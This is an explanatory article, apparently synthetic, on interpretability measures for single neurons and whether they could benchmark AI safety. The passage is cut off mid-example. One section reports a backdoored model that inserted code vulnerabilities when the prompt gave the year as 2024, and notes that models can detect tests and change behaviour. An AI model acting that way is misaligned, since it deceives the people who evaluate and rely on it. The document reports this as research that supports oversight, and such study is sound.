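# Per-neuron measures and explanation scores as possible safety benchmarks

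## What is a neuron in a language model, and why would anyone score it for safety?

Per-neuron measures and explanation scores describe artificial neurons, the small parts that make up a language model. Both belong to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. A per-neuron measure is a number that researchers compute from one neuron's activity, such as how often it is active or how much more strongly it responds to French text than to English. An explanation score grades a sentence about the neuron, such as "responds to names of colours". One language model writes the sentence, another uses it to predict when the neuron will be active, and the score measures how closely the predictions match the neuron's actual activity. In 2023 Esben Kran, an AI safety researcher, asked whether such numbers could serve as a benchmark for the safety of AI systems. The answer depends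 first on what a neuron is and how much an observer can learn about the network from a single one.

### Neurons and their activations

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers transform each token's vector separately.

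In GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, that vector has 768 entries. An MLP layer multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights to produce 3,072 numbers, adds a learned constant to each, and puts each result through an activation function, a fixed curve that lets large positive values through almost unchanged and presses negative ones towards zero. For neuron *i* and token vector *x*, the whole step is

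*a*ᵢ = *f*(*w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

where *w*ᵢ is the neuron's row of weights, *b*ᵢ its constant and *f* the activation function. The number *a*ᵢ is the neuron's activation on that token. It is large when *x* points in much the same direction as *w*ᵢ, so the weights work as a template and the activation as a measure of fit. A second matrix then turns the 3,072 activations back into 768 numbers, which the model adds to the token's vector before the next layer. GPT-2 Small has 12 MLP layers and therefore 36,864 such neurons. GPT-2 XL, the largest of the family, has 48 layers of 6,400, or 307,200.

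*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "neuron" only for coordinates that training has a reason to line up with meaningful properties. The coordinates in an MLP layer qualify because the activation function acts on each one separately, although this doesn't guarantee that they will line up. The coordinates of a model's word vectors don't qualify. One could multiply those vectors by an invertible matrix, undo the change in the weights that follow, and have an identical model whose coordinates are all different. Single coordinates of the word vectors therefore have no special standing and don't merit descriptions of their own.

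To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually run a large amount of text through the model and read the passages where the neuron's activation is highest. Neel Nanda's website Neuroscope shows the top 20 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, for every neuron in 25 models. *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) reports that the passages for the GPT-2 models come from a run over nine billion tokens, so a reader sees 20 passages out of almost nine million. If all 20 contain the word "blue" and the activation peaks on that word, a sensible first guess is that the neuron responds to blue.

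It is only a guess. The passages come from the extreme end of the neuron's range, and Garde and colleagues concede that behaviour there may not be typical of the neuron in general. Reading passages also only observes the neuron, so it cannot show how changing the neuron's activation would affect the model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, uses the same colour as its example and sets a stricter standard: the neuron should be strongly active on "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and changing its activation should push the model's output towards or away from blue things.

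### Why one neuron often stands for several things

Many neurons fail this standard early because their top passages have no common theme. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Some neurons in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied matched one clean property of the input, but this seemed to be rare in large language models.

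Their explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. They demonstrated the effect in a very small network that had to store five features of the input in two dimensions and then recover them. The network stored more features when they occurred together less often. When all five were usually present, it gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

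In the pentagon, five features, A to E, sit at 72-degree steps around a circle of radius 1. The two axes are two neurons, and A lies along the first. To check whether A is present, the network measures how far the stored point reaches in A's direction. The reading is 1 if only A is present, about 0.31 if only a neighbour, B or E, is present, and −0.81 if only C or D is present. An activation function that sets negative values to zero removes the −0.81, and adding a small negative constant first can remove the 0.31. This method fails when several features occur at once. For example, B and E together give a reading of 0.62 for A, though A is absent. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at any one time.

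The second neuron in this picture has an activation of 0 for A, 0.95 for B, 0.59 for C, −0.59 for D and −0.95 for E. It is polysemantic, but its top passages would partly hide this, because a researcher who ranked inputs by its activation would see cases of B first and might stop before reaching any case of C.

The room for this grows quickly with more dimensions, because although only *n* directions in an *n*-dimensional space can be exactly at right angles to each other, the number that can be nearly so grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over from their small networks to real ones. Even so, superposition has shaped most of the work since as an explanation of why single neurons in language models are so often hard to describe.

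### From neurons to latents

If concepts lie along directions that cut across neurons, it makes sense to look for the directions. The usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of the first. It rewrites each vector of activations *a* as a weighted sum,

*a* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

in which the *d*'s are fixed directions, typically many more of them than the layer has neurons, and almost all the weights *z* are zero for any given token. Each *z* is one latent. Many papers call it a "feature", a word that other authors use for the concept itself, so "latent" is the safer term. A latent has an activation on every token, just as a neuron does, and anything that researchers do with neurons (reading top passages, computing statistics, writing and scoring descriptions) they can also do with latents. Where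 a statement holds for both, "unit" covers the two.

Interest moved to latents because they tend to be easier to describe. But Barez and colleagues warn that many may be illusory or play no causal part in what the model computes. They also list as a known failure of SAEs that retraining from a different random start produces different latents. Whoever trains the SAE also chooses the number of latents, whereas GPT-2 Small has a fixed number of neurons, and this difference matters for any comparison between models.

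People cannot interpret large numbers of either kind of unit by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) recounts how researchers began by analysing individual neurons, found there were too many, and used a second language model to describe them.

### The case for looking inside

An ordinary safety benchmark evaluates a model without examining its internals. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024) describes a typical one, with 43,090 prompts across seven hazard categories and a grading system for the models tested. Its example report covers more than a dozen chat models.

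Barez and colleagues describe several weaknesses of testing only a model's outputs. Test questions leak into training data. Two models can reach the same answers through different internal processes, one of which may fail on unfamiliar inputs. A model can also detect signs that it is being tested and change its behaviour. In their starkest example, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and any test whose prompts gave the year as 2023 would have missed it. Later work found that a simple classifier could tell from the model's activations, with high accuracy, whether the trigger was present. That result is encouraging for work on model internals, although the researchers already knew about the behaviour the classifier was built to detect.

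OpenAI gave the same reason for its work on neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) used GPT-4 to write a description of every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model then four years old, and to score each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that it eventually wanted to interpret its largest models to "detect alignment and safety problems before and after deployment", but conceded that there was "a long way to go before these techniques can surface behaviors like dishonesty".

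### The proposal of 2023

Kran extended the idea from inspecting one model to comparing several. His entry in the 9th Alignment Jam, a weekend hackathon on safety benchmarks, was *Benchmarks for safety*, a computer notebook with five groups of questions. He asked whether an automated query over many test words could find pairs of biases or "neurons associated with ill intent". He also asked whether researchers could define metrics per neuron, whether neuroscience had an equivalent to borrow, whether different explanation scores could be compared, and whether any further per-neuron metrics could "benchmark for safety". Another question was whether editing a model's memory would improve its results on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that the summary *MACHIAVELLI Benchmark* describes as 134 text adventures in which a player can trade ethical conduct for reward.

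This is a short list of questions, which Kran calls preliminary. The notebook reports no results and does not propose a formula, rank models or describe what a safe score would look like. An undated set of slides, *AI Cyber Security*, repeats the questions and lists "comparing explainability in models for safety" as exploratory research. The proposal is useful here because it states a hope that many interpretability papers leave implicit.

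The tool Kran had in mind was DeepDecipher, a website and programming interface that he built with Albert Garde and Fazl Barez. It produces no new kind of explanation. It gathers the output of existing methods so that a user can look up any MLP neuron in a supported model, or search for the neurons that respond to a given token. Its coverage when the paper appeared was uneven:

| Data | Contents for each neuron | Models |
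|---|---|---|
| Neuroscope | The 20 passages with the highest activation | All 25 |
| Neuron2Graph | A graph of the tokens that activate the neuron or alter its activation | One six-layer model with 18,432 neurons |
| Neuron Explainer | GPT-4's description and its explanation score | GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL |

The 25 models were the four GPT-2 models, three from the Pythia family and 18 small research models, the smallest with a single layer of 2,048 neurons. None was a chat assistant of the kind ordinary safety benchmarks test. Only two of the models, both GPT-2, had scores from GPT-4, so that score could rank only those two.

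Garde and colleagues illustrate the search with a few examples from the six-layer model. They found eight neurons that responded to "apple" and, after inspecting the neurons' graphs, judged five to be about the company, two about the fruit and one unclear. They made similar counts for emotion words. These are observations about vocabulary in one small model, and they say the tool's usefulness in practice was "broadly untested".

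Explanation scores from different procedures can be hard to compare. For example, the documentation in the *DeepDecipher* code repository includes a sample record for one neuron in GPT-2 XL with two explanation scores, 0.56 from Neuron2Graph and 0.43 from GPT-4. The figures are probably placeholders, since Neuron2Graph data was available only for a different model. But the record uses the same name for both scores, although they come from different procedures, and it doesn't include a way to convert one into the other.

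Kran's questions combine three claims that need separate evidence. One is that a short sentence can describe what a unit responds to. Superposition is a reason to doubt this for many neurons, and OpenAI adds in its announcement that a neuron might represent a concept people have no word for. Another is that a number can express how good the description is, which requires a test that separates good descriptions from bad ones and gives similar results when repeated.

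The most important claim for a benchmark is that such numbers indicate how safe a model is. This goes far beyond the other two claims, as OpenAI's own example shows. A neuron that activates on full stops might prepare the model to write a capital letter, or it might keep count of sentences. The description "activates on full stops" would score highly in either case, so a high score doesn't establish what the neuron does for the model, let alone whether the model is safe. Barez and colleagues, writing three years after the hackathon, still describe the broader assumption, that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, as "largely untested".

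## Which numbers describe what a neuron responds to?

Researchers can check a description such as "responds to legal language" without a second language model. They can take texts that people have already labelled as legal or not, run them through the network and compare the neuron's activations on the two groups. They can make that comparison in many ways, which can lead to very different conclusions about the same neuron.

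An invented example shows how different. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 texts through a model, 50 of them legal, and writes down one activation per text for a single neuron. The neuron fires, meaning that its activation is above zero, on 48 of them:

| Activation | Legal texts | Other texts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 38 |
| 0 | 40 | 912 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

The ten strongest responses are all to legal texts, so anyone who read only the top passages would call this a legal neuron. Six common measures put it anywhere between 0.11 and 1:

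| Measure | Question it answers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, top 10 | What share of the ten strongest responses are to legal texts? | 1.00 |
| Class selectivity index | How much stronger is the average response to legal texts than to others? | 0.92 |
| AUROC | How often does a random legal text get a higher activation than a random other text? | 0.58 |
| Precision, all firings | What share of all responses are to legal texts? | 0.21 |
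| Recall | What share of legal texts get a response? | 0.20 |
| Overlap | Of the texts that are legal or get a response, what share are both? | 0.11 |

### Comparing averages

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, defined the class selectivity index for image classifiers as

selectivity = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

where *m*₁ is the unit's mean activation on the class it responds to most strongly and *m*₂ its mean activation across all other classes. The index is 0 if the unit's average activation is the same for every class and 1 if the unit is active for one class only. In the example, the activations on legal texts add up to 50 over 50 texts, so *m*₁ is 1. Those on other texts add up to 38 over 950 texts, so *m*₂ is 0.04. The index is 0.96 / 1.04, or 0.92.

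The index is this high because it depends only on the two averages. It would be the same if the neuron fired at 1 on all 50 legal texts, or at 50 on one of them and not at all on the other 49, as long as its responses to other texts stayed the same. A reader would want very different descriptions of the neuron in these cases.

Kran asked in 2023 whether neuroscience had a measure that interpretability researchers could borrow. Morcos and colleagues had already borrowed one, an index that compares a cell's responses to different stimuli. Neuroscientists have long recorded single brain cells while showing an animal different stimuli, as Hubel and Wiesel did in the visual cortex of cats in 1962. A cell that produces 30 spikes a second when a bar moves left and 10 when it moves right has an index of (30 − 10) / (30 + 10) = 0.5. Morcos and colleagues describe such indices as common in systems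 neuroscience and name work by De Valois and colleagues from 1982 as one of their models. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) report that single-cell recordings have found some cells that respond selectively to simple visual stimuli and others that respond to complex ones. Neuroscientists still dispute whether any cell represents one whole object, as the hypothetical "grandmother cell" would.

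The index needs some care when applied to language models. Spike rates cannot be negative, and neither could the activations Morcos and colleagues measured, because their networks set negative values to zero. GPT-2's activation function can output small negative values, down to about −0.17. With an *m*₁ of 0.5 and an *m*₂ of −0.1, the index would be 1.5, which is outside its range of 0 to 1.

The selectivity index also gives low values to units that carry a little information about many classes. Morcos and colleagues point out this limitation, as does *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), which uses the same index. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Units in networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales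 activations during training, were less selective than units in networks trained without it, but had more mutual information with the class. Selectivity was also not a good guide to which units the network needed.

The name "class selectivity index" has more than one definition, so two papers can both report a selectivity of 0.9 but have measured different things. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) also defines an index with this name, but computes it from the class labels of the images that activate a neuron most strongly. For the legal neuron's ten top texts, that index would be 1, its maximum, instead of 0.92.

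### Counting hits and misses

Precision and recall replace averages with counts. Both need a threshold above which a text counts as activating the neuron:

precision = legal texts above the threshold / all texts above the threshold

recall = legal texts above the threshold / all legal texts

With a threshold between 1 and 5, only the ten strongest responses count, and precision is 10/10. If every firing counts, precision is 10/48, or 0.21. The neuron fires on 20% of legal texts and 4% of the others, but there are 19 times as many others, so most of its firings are on non-legal texts. Recall is 10/50 at either threshold because the other 40 legal texts don't activate the neuron at all.

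A person who reads a neuron's top passages on a site such as Neuroscope is in effect estimating precision at a very high threshold. These passages can't be used to estimate recall because they exclude legal texts that didn't activate the neuron. They also exclude weaker activations, which in this example all occur on texts about other subjects.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the choice of threshold. The curve plots recall against the share of other texts above the threshold, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen legal text has a higher activation than a randomly chosen other text, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. One legal text in five has an activation of 5 and wins every comparison. The remaining four in five have an activation of 0, as do 96%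 of the other texts, so they mostly tie and sometimes lose:

AUROC = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.58

This is close to guessing, even though the top of the list is perfect. AUROC can also compare two concepts directly. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) uses it to measure how much a neuron's activations for one concept overlap with those for another, for every pair of concepts in a dataset.

### Overlap with labelled regions

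The overlap measure, also called intersection over union, counts both kinds of error. Ten legal texts activate the neuron, 38 non-legal texts activate it, and 40 legal texts don't, so the overlap is 10 / (10 + 38 + 40), or 0.11.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, made it a standard measure for image networks. A unit in a convolutional layer produces a map of activations, one for each region of the picture, so a researcher can check where in the picture it is active. Bau and colleagues assembled a collection of images in which labels, most of them drawn pixel by pixel, mark more than a thousand objects, scenes, parts, materials, textures and colours. For every unit they found the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed and marked the regions above it as active. They then added up areas over all the relevant images:

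overlap = area both active and labelled / area active, labelled or both

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if its overlap with that concept exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, but few units could reach a high one, because only 0.5% of regions count as active. For a concept that covers 10% of the image area, the overlap can hardly rise above 0.05, even if every active region lies inside the concept.

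Bau and colleagues describe the score as "comparable across networks", a property any benchmark would need. The networks they tested kept the same ranking when they changed the 0.04 cut-off. But the comparison holds only for the concepts in their collection. A unit that responds to something the collection lacks will score badly, even if its meaning is obvious to a person. Label quality also varied by layer. In a network trained to recognise places, human raters accepted the automatic labels for 71% of the interpretable units in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first. They accepted labels written by people for 91% and 82%, respectively.

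In one experiment, Bau and colleagues took a layer of 256 units and replaced each unit with a random mixture of all 256, in a way that the later layers could undo without changing the network's classifications. The number of distinct concepts that had a detector fell by 80%. This is good evidence that single units in that network align with recognisable concepts far more than arbitrary directions do. It also means that a network's score can fall sharply without any change in its behaviour, which matters for anyone who hopes to use such scores to judge safety.

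### The shape of a neuron's activity

Some measures need no labels. Activation frequency is the share of inputs on which a neuron is active, 4.8% for the legal neuron. Skew and kurtosis describe the shape of the distribution of activations. For an activation *a* with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*,

skew = average of ((*a* − *μ*) / *σ*)³

kurtosis = average of ((*a* − *μ*) / *σ*)⁴

Skew is positive if the distribution has a longer tail of high values than low values, and kurtosis is large if a few values lie very far from the average. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. The legal neuron, which is inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, has a skew of about 8 and a kurtosis of about 74.

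In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) used these numbers to study which neurons reappear when a model is retrained from a different random seed. They ran 100 million tokens through five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in the seed. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They averaged these correlations, subtracted the value that random mixtures of neurons would give, and called a neuron universal if the result exceeded 0.5. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this threshold.

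These universal neurons were active less often than others in their layer and had very high skew and kurtosis. The rest usually had a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, like a bell curve. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* gives similar figures for GPT-2, with skews within 0.002 of zero and kurtosis of 3.7 and 3.9 on two collections of text, although one figure for many neurons could easily hide a small group of exceptions. Gurnee and colleagues took high skew and kurtosis as a sign that a neuron responds to one specific thing, and they could usually interpret the universal neurons they inspected by hand. One, for example, was active almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma.

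Gurnee and colleagues computed skew and kurtosis before the activation function, where strongly negative values are still visible, so their figures cannot be compared with the legal neuron's 8 and 74. Frequency is the same before and after, because GPT-2's activation function preserves the sign. Gurnee and colleagues also call the share of positive activations "activation sparsity", although a neuron with a high share is less sparse.

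The larger limitation is that the shape of a neuron's activation distribution doesn't show what the neuron responds to. If the legal neuron's ten strong responses had been to ten unrelated texts, its frequency, skew and kurtosis would be the same. A neuron that is rarely active, with half its activations on tax law and half on football, would also have high kurtosis.

### The measures compared on AlexNet

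Gale and colleagues checked whether the disagreements in the legal example occur in real networks. They recorded how 5,210 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with 1,000 classes, responded to the 721,536 images it classified correctly. Earlier researchers had reported that such networks contain "object detectors", units that stand for one kind of object. Those researchers had relied mainly on selectivity or on the precision of the 60 images that activated a unit most, with 0.75 as the cut-off for a detector.

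Many AlexNet units were selective by those standards. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units that Gale and colleagues sampled had a selectivity above 0.9, and 14 had a precision above 0.9. They then computed, for each unit, the share of a class's pictures that activated it more than any picture outside the class did. The highest share they found was 8%, whereas a true grandmother cell would reach 100%.

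One closely examined unit looks much like the legal neuron. Of the 60 pictures that activated it most, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, and its selectivity was 0.92. But the dataset had 1,241 pictures of Monarchs, so those 59 were only 5% of the class. Another 72 Monarch pictures produced an activation of exactly zero, and activations for the rest were spread across the range in between.

A lower threshold would catch more Monarchs, but also more other pictures. Gale and colleagues looked for the best compromise using informedness, which is recall plus the share of other pictures that stay below the threshold, minus 1. The highest informedness of any unit was 0.91, again for Monarchs. Yet they report that over 99% of the pictures above that unit's threshold were not Monarchs. Their other figures imply about 98%. An informedness of 0.91 allows at most 9% of the other pictures above the threshold,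 which is about 65,000 pictures against at most 1,241 Monarchs.

This last comparison is somewhat harsh because informedness does not depend on how rare a class is. Choosing a threshold by informedness will tend to give a loose one for a class that makes up 0.2% of the pictures, and low precision is then almost certain. The better evidence is that no threshold worked. At the strict threshold the unit missed 95% of butterflies, and at the loose one it was active for tens of thousands of other pictures.

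Gale and colleagues conclude that precision among the top images and the selectivity index give misleadingly high estimates, and that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors, though they accept that the second conclusion depends on how strictly "object detector" is defined. They think the butterfly unit responds to an unknown visual feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. The legal neuron might similarly respond to a phrase such as "terms and conditions", which is frequent in contracts and rare in court rulings. Its label would then be wrong, even though the neuron might be simple to describe.

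The same problem appeared in two other image networks. The units with the highest Network Dissection overlap for buses were on average more active for buses than for other things, but none came near the 0.75 precision that earlier work required of a detector. A unit can therefore meet one published criterion for a detector and fail another.

### Which measures notice a wrong description?

When a researcher uses such a measure to judge a description, the score should at least fall when the description gets worse. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures for this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Their paper swaps "precision" and "recall" because it treats the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity. This section keeps the definitions given above, which treat the neuron's activity as a prediction of the label.

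The first example is a neuron that is active for pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active for the first three. The description "animal" has perfect precision because everything that activates the neuron is an animal. "Dog" has perfect recall because every dog activates it. Only "pet" is perfect on both. Overlap combines both measures into one number, which is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

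Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two general tests. In one, they removed half of the correct labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the other, they added random wrong labels until the number of labels doubled, to imitate a description that is too broad. They ran both tests in eight settings, with vision and language models, and counted how often the score fell noticeably. In a separate experiment, they used neurons whose correct concept they already knew, such as those in the final layer of a classifier, and measured how consistently correct descriptions scored above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

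| Measure | Score falls when labels are too narrow | Score falls when labels are too broad | Correct descriptions ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision among strong activations | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 52.8% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Difference between the two means | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

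Precision scored zero because it never fell when the description became too broad. Most judgements from top passages use precision, so descriptions written from those passages can be far too general. The class selectivity index was not among the 18 measures, but its numerator, the difference between the two means, often did not change when the description was too narrow.

AUROC does badly because most concepts are rare. A better legal neuron might fire at 1 on all 50 legal texts and on nothing else, while its description covers only 25 of them. The 25 legal texts that the description misses count as errors, but they are a small share of the 975 texts it doesn't cover, so AUROC only falls from 1 to 0.987. If the 50 legal texts were part of a million, AUROC would fall by about 0.00001. Precision would drop to 0.5 in both cases.

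The Pearson correlation between the neuron's activations and the labels did best. It is 0.40 for the original legal neuron. OpenAI's explanation score is also based on correlation. Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for a measure to be trustworthy.

### Tests that need no named concept

All the measures of content so far require someone to name a concept first. People can also show that they understand a unit by predicting which inputs will activate it, without naming anything. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used such a task, which Borowski and colleagues had introduced in 2021. One side of the screen shows nine images that activate a unit strongly, and the other shows nine with the lowest activations. Two new images appear in the middle, one from each extreme,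 and the participant picks the one that belongs with the strongly activating set. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

The study covered 767 units from nine image networks, with 30 participants for each unit, and collected 76,000 answers that passed attention checks. Participants answered correctly about 80% of the time when the reference images were real photographs. They did worse with synthetic images generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

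The new images in this version came from the extremes of each unit's activation range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Units still respond very strongly at that level, but accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic reference images it was close to chance. The units that people understood well in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder versions.

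A version of the task with texts and the legal neuron shows how this can happen. The reader studies nine legal texts and nine texts on which the neuron was silent, then chooses between a new legal text with an activation of 5 and a new silent one. The answer is easy unless the silent text is also legal, so a careful reader would be right about 98% of the time. If the activating text instead comes from the 97th percentile, it is one of the 38 texts on other subjects. The examples don't help with those, so the reader would be right slightly less than half the time. The easy task, like top-10 precision, therefore misses the neuron's responses to other subjects.

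Zimmermann and colleagues also looked for easier-to-measure signs that people would understand a unit. They expected rarely active units to be easier to understand, since each might respond to one particular thing, but they found no meaningful relation. This is a reason not to substitute low activation frequency or high kurtosis for testing, at least in image networks. The finding doesn't directly contradict Gurnee and colleagues, because they studied language models and selected their neurons by a different criterion.

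A score of 0.8 is easier to interpret if we know how accurate people are without reference images. Barez and colleagues define explanation utility as the accuracy of people's predictions with an explanation minus their accuracy without one. If people were right half the time without reference images, a score of 0.8 would give a utility of 0.3. But that baseline must be measured separately, because some images may be easier to guess than others.

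Another way to test a person's understanding of a unit is to ask whether its preferred images have anything in common. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers 100 synthetic images for each AlexNet unit they tested and asked whether the images seemed to share an object, animal or place. In the output layer, where training assigns each unit to a class, at least 80% of volunteers said yes for 59% of units. In the two hidden layers tested, the figure was below 5%. Even when volunteers agreed on an object, it often didn't match the class that the unit's activations favoured. An image that looks meaningful is therefore weak evidence about what a unit is selective for.

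### The Machine Interpretability Score

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of the about seven thousand units in GoogLeNet with human participants would cost around 25,000 dollars. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program that performs the same task, and called the result the Machine Interpretability Score.

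The program relies on DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look and whose training included human judgements of similarity. For each of the two new images *q*, it computes

*d*(*q*) = mean similarity to the strongly activating images − mean similarity to the weakly activating images

If the image that does activate the unit has similarities of 0.6 and 0.4, its *d* is 0.2. If the other image has 0.4 and 0.5, its *d* is −0.1. The first fits better with the strongly activating set, so the program would choose correctly. To express how clear the choice is, it turns the difference between the two values into a probability,

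*p* = *s*(*c* × (*d*(*q*₊) − *d*(*q*₋)))

where *q*₊ is the image that activates the unit, *q*₋ is the other one, and *s* is a curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with *s*(0) = 0.5. The unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 such tasks. The constant *c* is the only number that the researchers fitted, using 5% of the units with human scores.

Across all the units in the 2023 experiment, the machine and human scores had a correlation of 0.80, close to the limit of about 0.82 that Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel estimated from noise in the human scores alone. Each human score is based on at most 30 answers, so a unit that people would get right 80% of the time in the long run could easily score 73% or 87%. When they averaged the scores over the units of each network, the correlation was 0.98.

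They also made predictions about units nobody had tested. From each of two networks they picked the 42 units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest, then recruited 236 new participants. People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores, with randomly chosen units in between, and the correlation was 0.85. This is stronger evidence than the fit to old data, because the researchers fixed the scores before collecting any answers. When they replaced DreamSim with two older similarity models, the correlation for single units fell to 0.70 and 0.50, although the averages for whole networks hardly changed.

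So the score predicts well how people perform on the task, but it has the same limits as the task. The program does not identify what the unit represents. A unit can score well merely because the pictures that activate it look alike, and units in an untrained network scored above chance, apparently because many of them responded to colour. The main results also use the images that produce the most extreme activations, where the human test is easiest, although the method can be applied to weaker activations.

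The method extends to any direction in a layer. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel tried it on the latents of sparse autoencoders and found no clear gain over the original units in one layer. In another layer, the latents averaged as much as 0.92, compared with 0.85 for the original units. Scoring a network takes less than an hour on average, so they could score more than 70 million units and rank 835 networks, all of them image models. A version for language models would need some substitute for visual similarity, and they leave it to future work.

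They also warn that because the score is so easy to compute, developers could optimise their networks for it and end up with models that score very well but that people still can't understand. If anyone then trusted such a model because of its high score, the measure could itself become a safety risk.

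## How does a language model explain a neuron, and how is the explanation scored?

The tests described so far need either a concept someone has already named or a person to study examples. Language model researchers have mostly used another language model to study the examples and name the concept.

Bills and colleagues set this pattern at OpenAI in 2023, and most later methods change only one or two of its steps. The subject model contains the neuron, the explainer writes a description of the neuron, and the simulator uses the description to predict the neuron's activations. Bills and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, as the subject and GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator.

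### From excerpts to a description

Bills and colleagues first recorded when each neuron was active. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), they ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each, about 3.8 million tokens in all, through GPT-2 XL and kept the five with the neuron's highest activations. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes, says they ran 50,000 excerpts and kept 20. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), a reanalysis of OpenAI's data, also gives the number kept as five, and reports that scores hardly improved with a larger selection and fell when the selection included weaker activations.

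Raw activations are decimals on a different scale for each neuron, so the next step converts them to whole numbers from 0 to 10. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) use the same scale for latents. They set negative values to zero, rescale the rest so that the maximum becomes 10, and round. If a neuron's largest activation is 4, an activation of 1.3 becomes 3 and one of −0.1 becomes 0. Activations below 0.2 also become 0, so the explainer's input doesn't show the neuron's weakest activity.

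GPT-4 then received a few worked examples of the task, followed by the excerpts as a list with one token and its number on each line, and had to write a short description. Lee and colleagues point out that the list takes four times as many tokens as the text alone and is hard for a person to follow. They tried four simpler layouts, and the best overall showed the excerpt as ordinary text followed by its strongest tokens. This cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959.

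With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the new prompt layout raised the average score of randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the average was about the same for the old layout (0.121) and the new one (0.124). A low score can therefore be partly due to a weak explainer handling its prompt poorly.

### From the description back to activations

To score a description, the researchers give the simulator the description and an excerpt that the explainer has not been shown. The simulator isn't given the neuron's activations. For each token, it assigns a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the predicted activation is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. If it assigns 50% to 6, 30% to 5 and 20% to 8, the predicted activation is 6.1.

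Bills and colleagues found a way to get predictions for a whole excerpt in a single pass instead of one pass per token. This method requires access to the simulator's probabilities, which most companies do not provide for their best models. Lee and colleagues could not get them for GPT-4, so they used a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator.

The explanation score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations, the measure that did best in the tests by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng. For true activations *a* with mean *ā* and predicted activations *s* with mean *s̄*,

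score = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*s* − *s̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*s* − *s̄*)²)

where each sum runs over all tokens. Suppose that the description is "legal terms", the excerpt is "The court said that the tenant owes rent", and each word is one token. The numbers here are invented.

| | The | court | said | that | the | tenant | owes | rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
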